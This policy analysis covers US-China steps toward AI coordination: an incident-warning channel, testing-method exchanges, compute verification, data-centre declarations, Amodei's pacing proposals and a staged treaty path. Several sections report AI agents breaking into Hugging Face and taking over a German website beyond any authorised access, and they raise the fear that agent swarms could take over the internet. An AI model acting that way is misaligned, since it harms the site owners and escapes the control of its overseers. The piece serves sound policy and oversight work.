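Washington and Beijing can put off deciding who stops first by beginning with steps that don't require either to stop anything, such as the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. The table ranks that channel and five other steps by how much trust and access they need, from least to most.

| Step | What each side would reveal or allow | Position in early December 2026 |
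|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That an AI system has caused trouble | The two governments agreed on a channel but have not defined an incident |
| Exchange of testing methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities in a model | Treasury Secretary Bessent expected one, but it is unclear whether it has begun |
| Joint verification research | Monitoring equipment, tried out on a few spare chips | Researchers have proposed it |
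| Data-centre declarations | Where its large sites are and what they contain | Neither government has publicly proposed them |
| Reciprocal visits | The inside of a few buildings | Neither government has publicly proposed them |
| Temporary joint pause | Its largest training runs, and enough access to prove they have stopped | President Trump opposes "brakes" |

The governments can exchange testing methods and reveal little if they begin with models whose weights are already public, since each can test those without the other's help. Scher and colleagues suggest common standards for checking whether such models could help someone make a biological weapon. Sharing tests for hacking is riskier, because a good test contains realistic targets and working attacks that a rival could learn from.

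Verification research is a smaller step than declarations because engineers can do it without entering or even listing a real data centre. They could build a power monitor or network tap together and let each side try to fool it. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson tested their monitors on an H200, a chip that Washington already lets Chinese companies buy case by case. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Each side might learn how to beat the monitors, but both would have to study the designs anyway before trusting them.

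A list of large data centres would reveal little new about the United States, because anyone can look up its biggest sites. It would reveal more about China, because outsiders can only estimate how much compute Chinese developers have, partly due to smuggling. Washington could use an honest list to judge how well its export controls work, so Beijing would probably want something in return. Visits would reveal the same facts and the layout of the buildings. The governments could start by practising chip counts at one commercial site in each country.

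A joint pause in training is the hardest of these steps, but a short pause is easier to check than a long one. In 90 days, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about one and a half times the computation used to train GPT-4, and far too little to overtake the leading developers. Colossus 2 could perform nearly 150 times as much in the same period. For a three-month pause, inspectors could therefore concentrate on the largest known sites and worry less about hidden ones. They would still need access to the known sites, which neither government has offered.

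### How the incident channel could work

Before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Specialists whom VOA interviewed that autumn described parts of a procedure, which could fit together like this:

1. An AI company reports a serious incident to its own government. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need rules that require this.
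2. Technical staff decide whether the incident passes an agreed threshold. Triolo suggests that they could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.
3. The staff warn their counterparts in the other country.
4. If the incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the warning quickly goes to both leaders, as Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution recommends.

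The reporting rule matters because companies may prefer not to disclose incidents, which would leave governments with no warning to pass on. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet.

The threshold is harder to settle. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds would have different results:

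| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | Warning | Probably none, because the damage was small |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | None | Probably none |
| An American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital (hypothetical) | Warning | Warning |

Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would have to tell Beijing when American AI agents had attacked an American company, though Washington might consider that a domestic matter. Under Chan's trigger, neither government would have to notify the other until agents had done serious harm. Both triggers could miss incidents in other countries, even though agents that can break into a German website can probably break into a Chinese one.

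Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that ordered an attack has no reason to report it. A prompt warning could also keep the victim of an accident from mistaking it for an attack.

A warning can be useful without including a model's weights or training methods. But describing how an agent broke in could reveal a weakness that the recipient might exploit. The sender could share the time of the break-in and the affected systems immediately, but withhold the technical details until engineers have fixed the weakness.

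Neither government has published a threshold, a deadline for warnings or a rule on whether military systems count. It is also unclear what a recipient may do with the information. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A warning channel probably stays within that limit because each government still runs its own data centres as it likes, but a joint rule that companies must test models before release might exceed it.

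### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some employees of AI companies have pressed for more than warnings. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to help build, with other countries, the means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research itself. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They think competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to do it together.

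The letter does not name China. Dean Ball, who signed it and works at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which also reprints the letter.

By one count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These are small minorities, but they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter, so their employees were not rebelling by signing it. OpenAI also helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a year earlier OpenAI's president had backed a political fund for candidates who favour light regulation, so the company's support may not extend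 to strict limits once the tools exist.

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed parts of the letter but thought it too mild. He complained that a phrase such as "emerging risks" lets readers think of today's security problems when some signatories have human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is vague but thinks this was worth it because it let people with different fears sign the same request.

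### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to slow the improvement of their models, though not to stop training them. He gave two reasons. AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this could outrun people's ability to control it. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

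- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety commitments.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, since some of these agreements could be legally difficult.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

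Companies have made the most progress on embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. But in December, Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. His view is commentary rather than an audit, but if he is right, companies that keep secrets from evaluators they have invited will resist Chinese inspectors much more.

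The other two steps depend on governments. In November Amodei outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law would not bind China, but it could give the US government some of the staff and powers that a treaty would need. He also praised the White House for setting up the incident channel.

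Amodei wants both negotiations with China and a larger American lead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". He supports tighter controls on chips, chip-making equipment and remote access. He thinks widening the lead over three to five years would leave both sides more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement could follow. He considers a worldwide pause unlikely, and in November called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

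The timetable is a weakness in this plan. Amodei fears that AI agents could take over the internet within a year, but the lead meant to make limits negotiable would take three to five years to build. Embedded evaluators and narrow agreements could start sooner, but he proposes no joint limit that would cover China during the dangerous period he describes.

A speed limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei compares it with the missile limits of 1972, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missile launchers, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Governments could instead limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, but inspectors would then have to know what the chips were doing, and researchers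 have not solved that part of verification.

Critics in both countries noted that Amodei's call for caution would benefit Anthropic or the United States. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei may still be right about the danger, but these objections show why a Chinese reader might see a request for caution that comes with tighter chip controls as an attempt to keep a lead.

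### Where a staged path would stop today

Scher and colleagues describe one way in which governments could build up to their full treaty. They present it as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and give no dates:

| Stage | What the governments would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips and declare a limited amount of what they find |
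| 2 | Open secure channels between senior officials, exchange yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | Negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are used |
| 4 | Put the treaty into force |
| 5 | Use the time to solve the safety problems |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely |

Washington and Beijing have taken some of these steps out of order. The incident channel resembles a stage 2 measure, but they have not made the stage 1 promise about AI cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids. That promise would need no inspectors. It would resemble the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but would be easier to break in secret because an attacker can pass the attack off as the work of criminals or an accident.

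Under present politics, this path stops at the first exchange of hardware lists. Stage 1 includes limited declarations, and stage 2 adds the locations and capacities of data centres. The reports would leave out model weights and algorithms, but Trump doesn't want to "integrate" with a rival he thinks he is beating, and China would reveal more than it learned.

Another difficulty with announcing training runs is that they can be short. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 47 hours, so a notice sent after the start might arrive too late to discuss. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for advance notice in 1988, when they agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead. But the other side's satellites can detect a missile launch and can't detect a training run, so China would have to trust that the United States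 had announced every run.

### What could change the politics

**AI incidents.** The 2026 break-ins have already changed some minds. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and a growing number of American lawmakers want new rules. Trump promised guardrails only in November, as technology outages in the United States were increasing. This suggests that disruption to ordinary life influences a president more than expert warnings do, though one case is weak evidence.

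The same incidents could speed up the race. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used an American company's models, so Beijing could blame American carelessness and see no reason to restrain its own developers. Armed forces may notice that hundreds of agents can attack together and want such a weapon. If an agent from one country shut down a hospital in the other, the victim might retaliate before anyone established that the shutdown was an accident.

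Many American voters already oppose new data centres, and a majority in one poll opposed a rush to superintelligence, but neither view is the same as support for a treaty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that a backlash could produce badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres, which would restrain only the United States. A president who expected such a ban might first seek a matching limit from China, but another might accuse the ban's supporters of helping Beijing win.

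The US presidential election of November 2028 could bring in a president who is more willing to negotiate, or one who campaigned on being tougher on China. Xi faces no competitive election, so China's terms may stay the same even if the American offer changes.

**The gap between American and Chinese AI.** Fist and colleagues, like Amodei, want to extend the American lead because it would give more time to manage the risks and would strengthen Washington's negotiating position. Cold War history is partly evidence against this approach, since the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles after it had nearly caught up. A narrower gap might make Beijing more willing to talk, but it might also frighten Washington into going faster. If China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter," Bessent said, according to The New Indian Express. A wider gap might let Washington slow down safely, but China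 would then see a freeze as permanent inferiority.

Fear of the technology may matter more than the size of the gap between the leading and trailing countries. The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's plan and finds that a trailing country stops racing when it expects greater harm from a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. On that reading, sharing incident reports and test results would help an agreement more than tighter export controls would. But a test that shows a model can disable a power grid also shows military leaders that it could be useful as a weapon.

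Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, became more optimistic about how people will handle advanced AI after the employees' letter appeared. He changed his published probabilities for several broad futures, largely because of the letter, and described them as "just my guesses". These probabilities concern general approaches to AI rather than the chance of a treaty on computing power.

Governments may never work through the stages in order. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a deal with China would begin with an emergency meeting around the president, who would have to use whatever was available, rather than with years of institution-building. The smaller steps would then matter mostly as preparation. If the two governments had already exchanged lists of their large sites and tested a monitor together, leaders could choose a limit on training and start checking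 it within weeks. Otherwise, they would have to choose between promises that nobody could verify and switching off the chips while foreign inspectors watched.
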